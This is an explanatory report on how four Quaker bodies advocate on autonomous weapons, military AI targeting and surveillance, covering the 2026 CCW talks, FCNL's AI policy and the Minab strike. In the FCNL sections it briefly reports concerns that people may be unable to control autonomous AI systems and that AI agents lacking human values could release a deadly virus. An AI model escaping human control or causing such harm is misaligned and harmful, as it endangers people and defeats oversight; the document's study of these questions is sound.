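# Quaker organisations' advocacy on military AI, autonomous weapons and surveillance

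## The Quaker peace testimony and the four organisations

The Religious Society of Friends, whose members call themselves Quakers or Friends, is a Christian movement that began in seventeenth-century England. Its founders taught that each person can have a direct relationship with God. Friends today, most of whom live in Africa and the Americas, differ widely in worship and belief, but they tend to share a few "testimonies", convictions they try to act on, such as integrity, equality and peace. The best known is the peace testimony, a long-standing refusal to take part in war or support it.

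Four Quaker organisations bring the peace testimony into politics. The Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO) works with diplomats, the Quaker Council for European Affairs (QCEA) with European institutions, and the Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL) with the US Congress. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC) works through relief, research and public campaigns. Their output on autonomous weapons, military AI and surveillance is uneven and in places thin. Not all Quakers share the pacifism behind this work. QUNO's *History and Values* says only that "most Quakers are pacifists".

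### From refusing to fight to addressing governments

George Fox, one of the founders of the Quakers, told government commissioners in 1651 that he lived in "that life and power that took away the occasion of all wars". In January 1661 the Fifth Monarchy Men, a small sect who expected Jesus to return as king of England, tried to overthrow the newly restored Charles II. The rising failed and Quakers came under suspicion, so Fox and eleven others signed a collective declaration to clear them of the plot. The copy at Leeds University Library is dated the 21st day of the 11th month of 1660, when the king received it. The English year then began in March, so the modern date is 21 January 1661, but Friends still call it the declaration of 1660. Quakers in Britain's *Our peace testimony*, a chapter of the British Friends' book of discipline, reprints the central passage, in which the signatories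 deny "all outward wars, and strife, and fightings with outward weapons".

Paul Buckley, who reread the full text for the American Quaker magazine Friends Journal, argues that the declaration was not an antiwar manifesto. The signatories promised that Quakers would not fight, but they did not ask anyone else to stop, and at one point they invited the government to turn its swords on sinners and transgressors. Their reason also applied only to Friends. They said the spirit of Christ that guided them does not change, and so would never move them to take up weapons. Buckley adds that Fox once scolded Oliver Cromwell for failing to use his army to overthrow the Pope. On this reading, the declaration provides no basis for lobbying governments against war.

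The demand on governments came later, as the statements collected in the British chapter show. In 1744 London Yearly Meeting was still telling its own members not to bear arms. (A yearly meeting is a national or regional association of local Quaker congregations, and also its annual business gathering.) By 1805 it was describing Friends as standing before the nation as "advocates of inviolable peace". In 1943 it criticised the Allied bombing of German cities and rejected "unconditional surrender" as a way to peace. New Zealand's Friends went furthest. In 1987, while many of them were making submissions to a government review of defence policy, they declared their total opposition to "all wars, all preparation for war" and challenged other New Zealanders to join them.

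The grounds for the testimony also shifted, and many Friends now rest it on the belief that there is "that of God" in every person. The phrase comes from Fox, who in 1656 urged Friends to walk cheerfully over the world "answering that of God in everyone", but its present prominence is fairly recent. According to the Quaker Ranter blog post *Steven Davison looks at “That of God” (Again)*, Rufus Jones revived the phrase from Fox's letters in the early twentieth century, and Lewis Benson wrote a scathing attack on both Jones and the phrase in 1970. London Yearly Meeting based the testimony on a similar belief in 1915, deriving it from the presence of Christ in all people and the brotherhood that follows from it. This argument reaches further than the declaration's, which rested on a divine command to Quakers and so bound only them. If there is something of God in everyone, including enemy soldiers,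 then what a government does to them is also a Friend's concern.

*The World We Seek* (2026), the policy statement that guides FCNL's legislative work, shows how the belief becomes a public position. Its preamble starts from the belief that every person has "that of God" within, and that people and the rest of creation have dignity and worth. This suggests that killing people, and therefore war, is wrong. The preamble doesn't say so, but the later section on peace does: "No war is justified." The section on criminal justice applies the same idea to individuals, opposing the death penalty because execution "denies the sacredness of human life". The preamble describes FCNL's work as "urging leaders in government to embrace specific policies and actions". The direction of those policies follows from a further claim, that only peaceful means can bring peace and security.

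A critic could accept that every person has worth and still conclude that a state must sometimes kill an attacker to save his victims. FCNL addresses the hardest case, a genocide that the host country cannot or will not stop. It notes that the UN recognises an international responsibility to protect people there, then commits itself to nonviolent responses consistent with Quaker values. This answer is consistent, but it will not persuade a legislator who holds other values. FCNL therefore also argues on practical grounds that a larger military provokes fear and retaliation, that threats breed the hostility that leads to war, and that military budgets displace spending on human needs.

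British Friends similarly combine religious and practical arguments. Quakers in Britain's *Peace briefing for MPs* opens with the belief that all life is precious, then argues that higher military spending can fuel arms races and leave a country less safe, and ends with specific requests, such as suspending arms licences to Israel. An MP can test the claim about arms races against the evidence and accept it without being religious. The belief that all life is precious explains why Friends keep making the case when the practical argument is going badly.

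### Discernment

Friends decide on shared positions through discernment, a way of reaching decisions by worshipful listening and without a vote. According to Quakers in Britain's *General counsel on church affairs*, a business meeting is a meeting for worship and begins in silence. The clerk, whose role is between that of a chair and a secretary, introduces the matter. Friends then speak to the meeting as a whole, not to one another, and pause after each contribution. The guidance discourages rhetoric, scoring debating points and lobbying. When the clerk senses that the meeting is moving towards unity, he or she drafts a minute on the spot. The meeting accepts the minute, amends it or postpones the decision.

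Friends decide whether to make a public statement by discernment rather than by vote. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting's *Discernment Clearness and Decision Making* describes the aim as "unity, not unanimity". If sixty Friends favour a statement and forty have doubts, the sixty cannot adopt it on numbers alone, because "neither an individual nor a majority has authority", according to Quakers Aotearoa's *The Quaker Handbook*. They must keep listening for what the forty have seen. The forty have no simple veto either, as British Friends advise against blocking a minute that the general body of the meeting feels to be right. They accept that a minority view may persist after the decision.

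Unlike an executive, the clerk cannot make the decision. The clerk proposes wording, but only the meeting can say whether it represents the meeting's mind. Friends also distinguish discernment from ordinary consensus, because they believe they are seeking God's will and not terms that everyone can accept. Outsiders cannot check that belief, but they can see that the method is slow and that any policy it produces has already faced the objections of the people in the room. The British guidance accepts that a meeting's decision may later turn out not to have been the right one.

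Before adopting its policy on AI, FCNL held listening sessions, where one question was whether AI could help Friends discern the truth. FCNL's *Resource Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) answers that AI can gather and sort information, but that discernment depends on a group attending to the leadings of the Spirit, and "it's not clear at this point how AI would assist".

### The four bodies

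American Friends set up AFSC, the oldest of the four organisations, in Philadelphia on 30 April 1917, just over three weeks after the United States entered the First World War. The founders intended it to be a temporary body that would let conscientious objectors do relief work in France instead of military service, as Friends Journal's *American Friends Service Committee after 90 Years* recounts. It outlived the war, later shared a Nobel Peace Prize, and coined the phrase "speak truth to power", according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *American Friends Service Committee (AFSC)*. A Corporation of more than 100 Friends, many of them appointed by yearly meetings across the country, approves its board members, as AFSC's *2024 Annual Corporation Meeting* explains. Of the four, AFSC speaks most directly to the public, and investors and campaigners can act on its research into companies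 that supply surveillance and military technology.

FCNL grew out of the Second World War, during which an earlier Quaker committee had helped win broader protection for religious objectors in the conscription law. Friends wanted a more broadly based organisation to work on the problems of the coming peace, and they founded FCNL at Richmond, Indiana, on 11 June 1943, according to Penn Libraries, with headquarters in Washington. By FCNL's own count, its governing General Committee has about 180 members, most of them appointed by 26 yearly meetings and seven national Friends' organisations. The committee meets each November to set policies, which professional lobbyists then take to Congress, backed by a grassroots network of tens of thousands of people who can contact their own representatives. FCNL is nonpartisan and treats listening to opponents as part of its faith as well as a tactic.

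QUNO dates from 1948 and has offices in Geneva and New York. It represents the Friends World Committee for Consultation, which links Quakers internationally and holds consultative status at the UN. That status gives QUNO's staff access to UN meetings. The whole team numbers fewer than twenty, according to Quakers in the World's *QUNO*. Staff make formal statements and draft policy proposals, but QUNO's most distinctive method is quiet diplomacy. It invites diplomats, UN officials and others to a Quaker House for off-the-record conversations, where they can explore a position without committing their governments to it. QUNO counts the ban on landmines and the prohibition on recruiting child soldiers among the results it contributed to. Such claims are hard to assess because many states and organisations worked on both, and off-the-record conversations leave historians little evidence to check.

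QCEA, the youngest of the four, is based in Brussels, where Friends founded it in 1979 as a non-profit organisation under Belgian law, according to UNHCR's *Quaker Council for European Affairs*. The European yearly meetings support it and send representatives to its General Assembly. According to The Friend's *Epistle from the Quaker Council for European Affairs General Assembly* (2025), fourteen of the seventeen member organisations sent someone to Brussels that November. QCEA addresses the European institutions in a similar way to QUNO. In 2023, for example, it held three events on the idea of borders while the European Union was preparing its pact on migration and asylum. Friends Journal's *Quaker Council for European Affairs* describes these as quiet diplomacy, in which the parties talked openly in a neutral space.

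None of the four organisations has authority over the others, but they are linked. Friends Journal's *Quaker United Nations Office* lists AFSC as one of QUNO's three parent bodies, along with the world committee and the British Friends' department for peace work, and American yearly meetings appoint people to both AFSC and FCNL. None of the four can speak for all Friends. QUNO comes closest, since it describes its offices as representing the worldwide community of Quakers, but if most but not all Quakers are pacifists, its statements on weapons cannot reflect every Friend's view. FCNL's policies are the work of Friends in one country.

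### Autonomous weapons, decision support and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, an operator might launch an armed drone over a stretch of coast, where it circles until its sensors detect a signal that matches a certain type of radar, then dives on the source. The operator chose the area and the type of target, but nobody chose that particular radar or the moment of the attack.

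A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions, but leaves the decision formally to a person. For example, a program might search aerial footage and phone records and rank houses where enemy fighters may be staying. An officer then approves one of the houses, and a pilot bombs it.

The program may have done nearly all the work of finding that house, but it is still not an autonomous weapon, because no attack happens until the officer approves it. The drone is an autonomous weapon because no human acts between its activation and its attack. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons in this sense would therefore not cover the targeting program, even if the officer spent only twenty seconds on each house.

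Campaigners judge those twenty seconds by a separate standard, meaningful human control, which requires that a person understand each use of force and be able to decide on it and stop it. An officer who hurriedly approves a strike on a house without knowing why the program picked it would not meet this standard. The officer would meet it with access to the footage behind the recommendation, time to find out who else lives in the house, and the ability to call the aircraft back.

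FCNL describes autonomous weapons more loosely in its resource paper, as systems that "can be operated without significant human oversight", which might well include the hurried officer's program. The difference matters a great deal to anyone drafting a treaty or a bill, but it matters little to FCNL's moral position, because in its policy statement FCNL opposes "using any technology for coercion, violence, or lethal attacks".

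## Diplomacy at the United Nations and the European Union

### QUNO's call for a treaty

Yvette Issar, who runs QUNO's peace and disarmament work in Geneva, asked British Friends in November 2026 to help press for a treaty on autonomous weapons, days before governments met there to decide what to do about them. According to *Yvette Issar*, a profile by the British Quaker study centre Woodbrooke, she took up the post in February 2026 after working as a humanitarian lawyer with the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), among others.

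In *Autonomous weapons*, an article on the Quakers in Britain website, Issar wanted states to launch negotiations at a conference on 16–20 November. The conference was for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons. QUNO would attend with Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, and both would press governments for "a strong basis for a treaty" and a clear, ambitious timetable.

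Issar first argued on moral grounds, citing a joint warning by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, that the world is close to "crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target and kill people. UN Geneva's *Lethal autonomous weapons controls* (2026) dates the warning to 25 August. Issar also argued that armies are building these technologies into warfare faster than states are setting limits, and she pointed to the human cost of advanced military technology in Gaza, Iran, Sudan and Ukraine.

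This second argument is looser than the first. Much of the technology used in those wars leaves the decision to a person, at least formally. The suffering in Gaza or Ukraine is a reason to worry about military technology in general, but a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave much of that technology unregulated. Issar does define the weapons broadly, as those that select and engage targets with "limited or no human intervention", and "limited" could include some systems that a stricter definition would exclude.

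Issar also urged readers to make their voices heard, which is an unusually public step for an office that prefers quiet diplomacy.

QUNO's earlier record on the subject is thin. QUNO's *Peace & Disarmament* lists news and publications from November 2022 to October 2025 on the arms industry, human rights and peacebuilding, but none of the titles mentions autonomous weapons or AI. An older QUNO list, covering 2016 to 2019, has nothing on them either. *Peace and Disarmament Representative*, QUNO's October 2025 advertisement for Issar's post, refers to "arms control and corporate responsibility" but not to autonomous weapons or AI.

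Some of the work may have been private. QUNO's *Areas of Work* records that in December 2025 QUNO invited diplomats to Quaker House for a closed briefing on the elections in Myanmar. A similar meeting on autonomous weapons might have left no public trace. The lists also have a gap between 2019 and 2022. Still, the public evidence suggests that QUNO came to this campaign late, and that its new representative contributed to the change.

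Other Friends had already joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which has more than 250 member organisations. Its members include FCNL and two Australian Quaker bodies, one in Canberra and one in Victoria.

### How the talks work

The CCW has a general convention and five protocols, most of which cover a particular kind of weapon. States could add a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons, but they decide by consensus, so one government can block it. The Carnegie Council contrasts this with the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority.

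Under the CCW's consensus rule, a government can reject a text simply because it would restrict a weapon the government wants to build. Unlike Quakers in discernment, governments have no duty to listen for one another's insights, though the two processes may sound similar.

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2013, at first informally and later in a Group of Governmental Experts. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that by late 2021 most states in the group wanted a binding instrument. Campaigners were by then talking of moving the negotiations elsewhere, but states kept them in the CCW and the group continued to meet.

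In 2024 the group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft possible rules but not decide whether they would be binding. *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024), a statement to the group by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the harm weapons cause, described the draft then under discussion as a good summary of the obligations needed to preserve meaningful human control. If that was right, states already had much of the content of a treaty two years before the November conference, but had not agreed to make it law.

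No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so a majority there could vote to open treaty negotiations over Russian or American objections, though it could not make either country join the resulting treaty. The Assembly held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, with officials from 96 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025).

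Separate talks under the General Assembly cover military AI more broadly, including targeting software that a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover. Klare (2026) reports that states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days in June 2026, the first such meeting under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. These talks are much further from producing rules than those under the CCW, although militaries already use decision-support systems widely.

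### The conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General Guterres opened the conference on 16 November with a video message calling for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026) reported. Two days later the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. QUNO was therefore asking for much the same thing as Guterres and the ICRC, and others could support it without sharing Quaker beliefs.

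Most governments supported it too. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) in The News International. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour and only about a dozen against, according to Edwards's Newsweek article *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). The CCW has only 128 member states, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), so the campaign must have included countries outside it. The difference between the two counts did not matter in Geneva, because a single objection could block a decision.

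Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia held up the agenda on the Monday and, when the talks ran over into Saturday 21 November, refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They gave themselves two years and left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

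States did not launch the treaty negotiations that QUNO had asked for. QUNO had also asked for a strong basis for a treaty, and what states agreed is weak, though it goes a little further than the 2024 mandate. That mandate required the experts to produce elements of an instrument, whereas states have now undertaken to produce the instrument itself and may yet adopt it as a binding protocol.

QUNO came closest to getting what it wanted on timing. The two-year deadline is clear, and it improves on the United States' proposal for five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. Whether it is ambitious depends on what happens in 2028, when Russia can object again as it did in 2026. The reported terms include no penalty for Russia if it lets the deadline pass.

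Observers disagreed about how useful the decision was. AFP's headline, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was hopeful. Løvold quotes a statement by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, calling the decision an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Tegmark's view seems more accurate as long as the work stays under the CCW, because the states that prevented negotiations can still prevent a treaty. The decision would be more useful if the majority used the two years to finish a text that it could take to the General Assembly.

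Any contribution QUNO made to this result would be hard to trace, because it was one small office among many organisations and some 100 governments that wanted the same thing, and any private conversations it had with delegates are off the record.

### The case against a treaty

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarises. It first argued that existing law already covers these weapons. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, and both rules still bind an army that uses an autonomous weapon. The United States held that nobody had established that such weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions.

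The second claim is that autonomy can protect civilians. A weapon that homes in on a certain type of radar may do less damage than a bomb dropped on the area where the radar is thought to be. The US government says that states' use of autonomous functions has shown this in practice, and that obstructing such innovation would be contrary to the humanitarian purposes of the CCW.

It also argues that states can adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and revise them as the technology changes. It adds that a treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it, so armies fighting side by side might be under different law.

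The claim about existing law is true but incomplete. The law requires a commander to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it does not specify how much the commander must know about what the weapon will hit, when it will strike, or what else will be nearby. Someone who launches a weapon to search a wide area for several hours may be unable to make that judgement about any particular strike. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to fill this gap by banning systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. He also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

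Those two bans would not rule out many of the weapons that the American argument about precision applies to. A radar-hunting missile, for example, aims at equipment, and its operator may have a good idea of where it will go, so a treaty that prohibited some weapons and put conditions on others could permit it. The precision argument is therefore a good one against banning all autonomy in weapons, but most supporters of a treaty are not asking for that. It is much less persuasive as a defence of weapons that would target people. Human Rights Watch has warned that these could misidentify their targets or discriminate against vulnerable groups, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when they do.

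The United States weakened its argument about speed by also asking for five more years. States began these talks in 2013, so on the American timetable they would take about eighteen years to produce a non-binding text.

Supporters of a ban have no complete answer to the problem of countries that refuse to join. They can reply that every treaty has this problem, and that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even among states outside it. This reply relies partly on a prediction about how governments will behave, and the record of earlier treaties is mixed.

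### Whether regulating a weapon accepts war

A strict pacifist might object to the treaty for the opposite reason, that it would permit too much. An officer with good information and plenty of time could decide to bomb a house full of enemy fighters, and the strike could fully meet the standard of meaningful human control while killing everyone inside. FCNL states in its policy statement that no war is justified. A Friend who agrees might find it odd to spend years helping diplomats specify how a person should supervise killing.

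This worry is also practical, because a government may find a war easier to defend at home if it can say that its weapons comply with agreed rules. Friends who helped to write those rules would have lent them some of their moral standing.

Asking a state to give up one practice does not endorse the others. Someone who wants to abolish the death penalty can campaign first to end the execution of minors without consenting to the execution of adults. Similarly, QUNO can oppose weapons that select their own human targets while also opposing all other weapons.

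This works well for prohibitions but less well for restrictions, and the treaty Issar supports would contain both. A clause that allows an autonomous weapon only if an operator can switch it off still permits the weapon, however strict the condition. Anyone who helps draft such a clause has to decide which conditions are good enough, and a pacifist would rather not make that decision.

The other main reply is that partial limits save lives while wars continue. Campaigners can point to the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW without waiting for the largest military powers. Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee* credits the coalitions behind those treaties, both chaired by Human Rights Watch, with helping to bring them about. The CCW's own 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons is an even closer precedent. States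 agreed to it before any army had put such weapons into general use.

These precedents are encouraging, but they concern weapons that armies could mostly do without. Several governments expect autonomous weapons to determine who wins future wars, and they will give them up less readily than blinding lasers. Limits also don't always last. In 2025 five European countries bordering Russia moved to leave the landmine treaty because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves.

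The argument from saving lives also creates a difficulty. If partial limits are good because fewer people die, then the American claim about precision matters. If autonomous weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, a campaigner who cared only about the number of deaths would have to welcome them. Issar's "moral red line" avoids that conclusion because it makes killing by machine wrong regardless of the number of deaths. But such a line can imply that killing by human decision is acceptable. QUNO can hold both positions if it treats the machine's decision as a further wrong, added to the wrong of killing. It must then avoid describing human control as making an attack acceptable.

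Quakers have long tolerated this tension between restricting weapons and rejecting them altogether. QUNO's recruitment notice for Issar's post says the office has contributed to laws including the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales without ending them. Quakers in the World describes Friends who campaign for "ending (or at least reducing) the arms trade". It also credits Quakers with pioneering a "demand side" approach to weapons control, which looks at why groups take up arms. QUNO's notice combines arms control with efforts to replace "militaristic and securitised approaches" with a shared idea of security.

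On this view, a treaty on autonomous weapons is one limited measure within a larger effort to remove the reasons for war. This position is reasonable and fits what QUNO has done on other weapons. However, these sources describe the practice without giving arguments for it, so they contain no answer for a Friend who thinks such rules help to legitimise war.

### QCEA in Brussels

QCEA has approached the subject mainly through European military policy. It hosted a group concerned with armed drones, most of which are not autonomous weapons, because a remote pilot chooses what to attack. But they raise many similar moral questions, because the attacker is in no physical danger and knows the people on the ground only through sensors and software.

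In 2019 QCEA objected to the European Peace Facility, a proposed fund outside the ordinary EU budget to pay for military operations and help equip partner countries' armed forces. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it objected to the EU's defence plans. Neither objection succeeded. Member states set up the fund in 2021 and soon used it to pay for weapons for Ukraine, and European military spending has risen sharply since.

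These objections concern the money and purpose behind European defence, and would apply with or without AI. However, the EU's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research, does address autonomous weapons. It bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that would strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control. This is the kind of partial limit that QUNO wants from the CCW, although it applies only to the fund, and member states can still develop such weapons with their own money.

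The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its rules on risky AI do not cover an army's targeting software. They do apply, though, to some of the systems that governments use in migration and border control. Both matters fall within QCEA's interests, particularly after its 2023 events on borders. QCEA is still active, but it appears to have said little publicly about either so far.

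## The Friends Committee's AI policy and its lobbying of the US Congress

On 16 November 2025 FCNL approved a section on AI for its policy statement, *The World We Seek*. A year later it was lobbying Congress for limits on military AI and had joined Stop Killer Robots. This was much more than the section's drafters had expected.

### How the policy came about

FCNL's Policy Committee drafted the section on AI and explained its thinking in a resource paper that also answers questions raised in listening sessions and in the committee's own deliberations. The committee argued that AI was advancing faster than governments could respond and was already influencing every area of FCNL's work. It also wanted the section to give staff "guidance and permission" to work with other organisations that supported regulation.

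The committee first considered adding language about AI throughout the policy statement. It settled on a single section in Part III, which is about helping people fulfil their potential, because it expected AI to affect mainly individuals and society. Part III also covers housing and health care. A separate passage on drones and autonomous systems is in Part I, which is about war.

When asked why FCNL did not simply call for the abolition of AI, the committee replied that the subject needed more nuance. Its paper lists benefits such as help with medical diagnosis and translation.

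FCNL had nobody ready to lobby on AI and was unlikely to hire anyone. The committee expected staff to use the policy mainly to join coalitions, including interfaith ones, and to sign letters, though they could do more if important legislation came up.

FCNL had no AI specialist in 2025, but its work on weapons had already led it to the subject. Legis1, a website that summarises lobbying disclosures, lists the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act among the bills FCNL's 23 lobbyists were working on in the third quarter of 2025. In May 2019 Diane Randall, then FCNL's executive secretary, spoke at a rally where faith groups asked the drone manufacturer General Atomics not to develop autonomous weapons, according to FCNL's page of her remarks (Randall, 2019).

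### What the policy says

The first of the two paragraphs in section III.2.12 describes AI and notes that even experts cannot fully explain how these systems reach decisions. It adds that some experts doubt whether people will be able to control autonomous AI systems, and concludes that policy must be "continuously probing, nimble, anticipatory, and protective". The section contains nothing else about human control and sets no standard for what a person must know or approve before a machine acts.

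The section has only one sentence on weapons, "We oppose autonomous AI weapons," and does not define such weapons or mention decision-support systems. The passage in Part I is more useful to a lobbyist because it also calls on the United States to set "clear oversight and accountability" for new means of warfare and to support international efforts to curb them. FCNL can therefore seek a ban on autonomous weapons and, if Congress refuses, ask for closer supervision of them.

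The Friends Committee makes broader demands on regulation. It wants federal law to keep uses of AI ethical and protect the public from misuse, especially children and other vulnerable people. Companies would have to label AI products clearly, and the products would be "subject to all civil and criminal liability". The liability clause could be effective, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But the clause doesn't specify whether the developer, the seller or the user should pay.

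The section's clauses on rights also require those who train AI systems to work to prevent harmful bias, and require any AI system to protect privacy and intellectual property, be affordable and be universally available. Read literally, the demand for universal availability covers targeting software, which FCNL presumably does not want everyone to have. The demand also fits poorly with the resource paper's warning that completely open access could harm children, and with the section's own opposition to AI's "excessive demands on energy, water, and land". The remaining clauses call for protecting democracy from AI manipulation and reducing the damage to jobs and incomes.

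### Bias, jobs and existential risk

The resource paper, which explains these positions, reports that many Quakers see autonomous weapons as the main reason to restrict AI significantly. The committee offers no survey to support this, but the view is unsurprising in a church known for its peace testimony.

The committee illustrates bias with the example of a bank that trains an AI system on its past loan decisions. If the bank's staff discriminated by race or religion, the system may learn to do the same. The committee also worries that developers will build in a political slant on purpose, and it cites accusations that this was done with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. It expects AI to displace workers in programming and customer service and to undermine creative work. It is also concerned about the environmental effects of the land, power and water that data centres use.

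The committee argues that AI agents could threaten humanity, for example by creating and releasing a deadly virus, if they become more powerful than people but lack human values. It reports that significant numbers of leading researchers put the chance of AI threatening human survival at 10% or more, but gives no source. It adds that nobody has shown how to give AI systems human values reliably, and that researchers disagree about whether to pause development until someone does.

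FCNL's formal position expresses alarm about control, but the approved section does not mention extinction, and the committee took no side on a pause.

Other Friends have examined the question in more depth, mostly in study material. The resource paper points readers to *A Grave New Urgency?*, a set of drafts on AI by a discernment group at the Quaker Institute for the Future. The group wanted to help Friends learn about AI and develop their own testimonies and legislative priorities. One participant, Gray Cox, published *Smarter Planet or Wiser Earth?* in 2023, and another, Keith Runyan, gave a talk on AI safety and existential threats the same year. The committee describes the drafts as "very much works in progress", so they are not an agreed Quaker position.

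### The school at Minab

On 10 November 2026, Allen Hester of FCNL announced in *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* that the organisation was increasing its focus on the Pentagon's use of AI, "especially in the targeting and control of deadly weapons systems", and was lobbying Congress for regulation. FCNL filed the article under nuclear weapons, which suggests that the work grew out of its existing disarmament programme.

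Hester began with the American attack on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, at the start of the war. He put the total death toll at 168 or more and noted that over 160 members of Congress had demanded an explanation. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 120 but counts only children, so the two numbers may well be compatible.

Hester was cautious about the cause, writing that the official investigation was continuing and that, according to early reporting, overreliance on AI "may be partly to blame". The evidence supports little more than that. Press reports citing American officials also give outdated intelligence and ignored warnings as causes, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

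AI's role in the wider campaign is much clearer. Maven, a military targeting system that Palantir supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault at Minab. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

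Outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI could both have contributed. If a database still listed a school as a military building, software that relied on it could recommend the school as a target even while working as intended. An officer might catch the mistake by checking recent photographs. But at more than 1,000 targets a day, the average is under a minute and a half per target. Many people share that work, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on Minab, but it does show why speed is a concern. Critics at a Washington hearing on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security, an online journal on national security law, describes a related danger, automation bias, in which operators trust a system's output too readily.

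Minab is an awkward example for a campaign against autonomous weapons, because Maven is a decision-support system and a ban on such weapons would not cover it. In June, a coalition of civil society groups addressed decision-support systems more directly by asking states to stop using AI in military targeting altogether (JURIST, *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*, 2026).

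### Anthropic, the new command and the argument for speed

Hester's next example was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He wrote that the company had opposed a Pentagon plan to use AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and had lost its contract as a result. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of American citizens, and that the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Just Security notes that the Pentagon also labelled the company a supply chain risk.

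Hester's word "plan" goes a little further than this. A customer may reject a restriction because it wants to do what the restriction forbids, or because it does not think a supplier should decide. Human Rights Watch treated the refusal as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, which is a reasonable but unproven inference. The dispute gives FCNL a stronger argument than the one about motive, namely that a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used. The limits depended on one company's contract, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. OpenAI has since agreed to provide it with AI services.

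Hester also cited the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to build and supply autonomous weapons across the armed forces. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told a House committee about the plan in April, according to *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026), and Reuters reported the command's creation on 30 September. The command is the best evidence in the article that the United States intends to use autonomous weapons widely.

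Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that AI gives an advantage in many military tasks, from understanding a battlefield to choosing targets. "We absolutely have to stay ahead," he told senators, as Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reported. The argument has some force. If Chinese forces could find and hit American ships in minutes while American officers needed an hour to respond, careful procedures might lead to many American deaths. A government might also fear that its rivals would ignore the limits it set for itself.

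Hester called this a "dangerous arms race narrative". FCNL gives a fuller answer in its policy statement, where it calls on the United States to take unilateral steps towards disarmament, "believing that other nations will respond affirmatively". That belief is hard to test, and an American official who doubted it would have little reason to slow down. FCNL has a stronger case when it asks for legal limits before the Pentagon expands its use of AI. Speed is worth much less if it leads an army to hit the wrong building, and a rule about who approves lethal strikes need not slow logistics or maintenance.

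Evidence also suggests that the Pentagon does not reliably restrain itself. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that some Pentagon AI projects did not closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it examined included work on target recognition.

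### The bills before Congress

FCNL had already addressed military AI in its recommendations on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The recommendations covered ten subjects, including military AI, cluster munitions and the war with Iran. FCNL asked Congress to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions and domestic surveillance, and to ban the "development or deployment of autonomous weapons". Those bans would not cover decision-support systems, which come only under a more general request that military AI should not expand further without clear legal limits and strong oversight by Congress.

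Current policy is much more permissive. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. A defence secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

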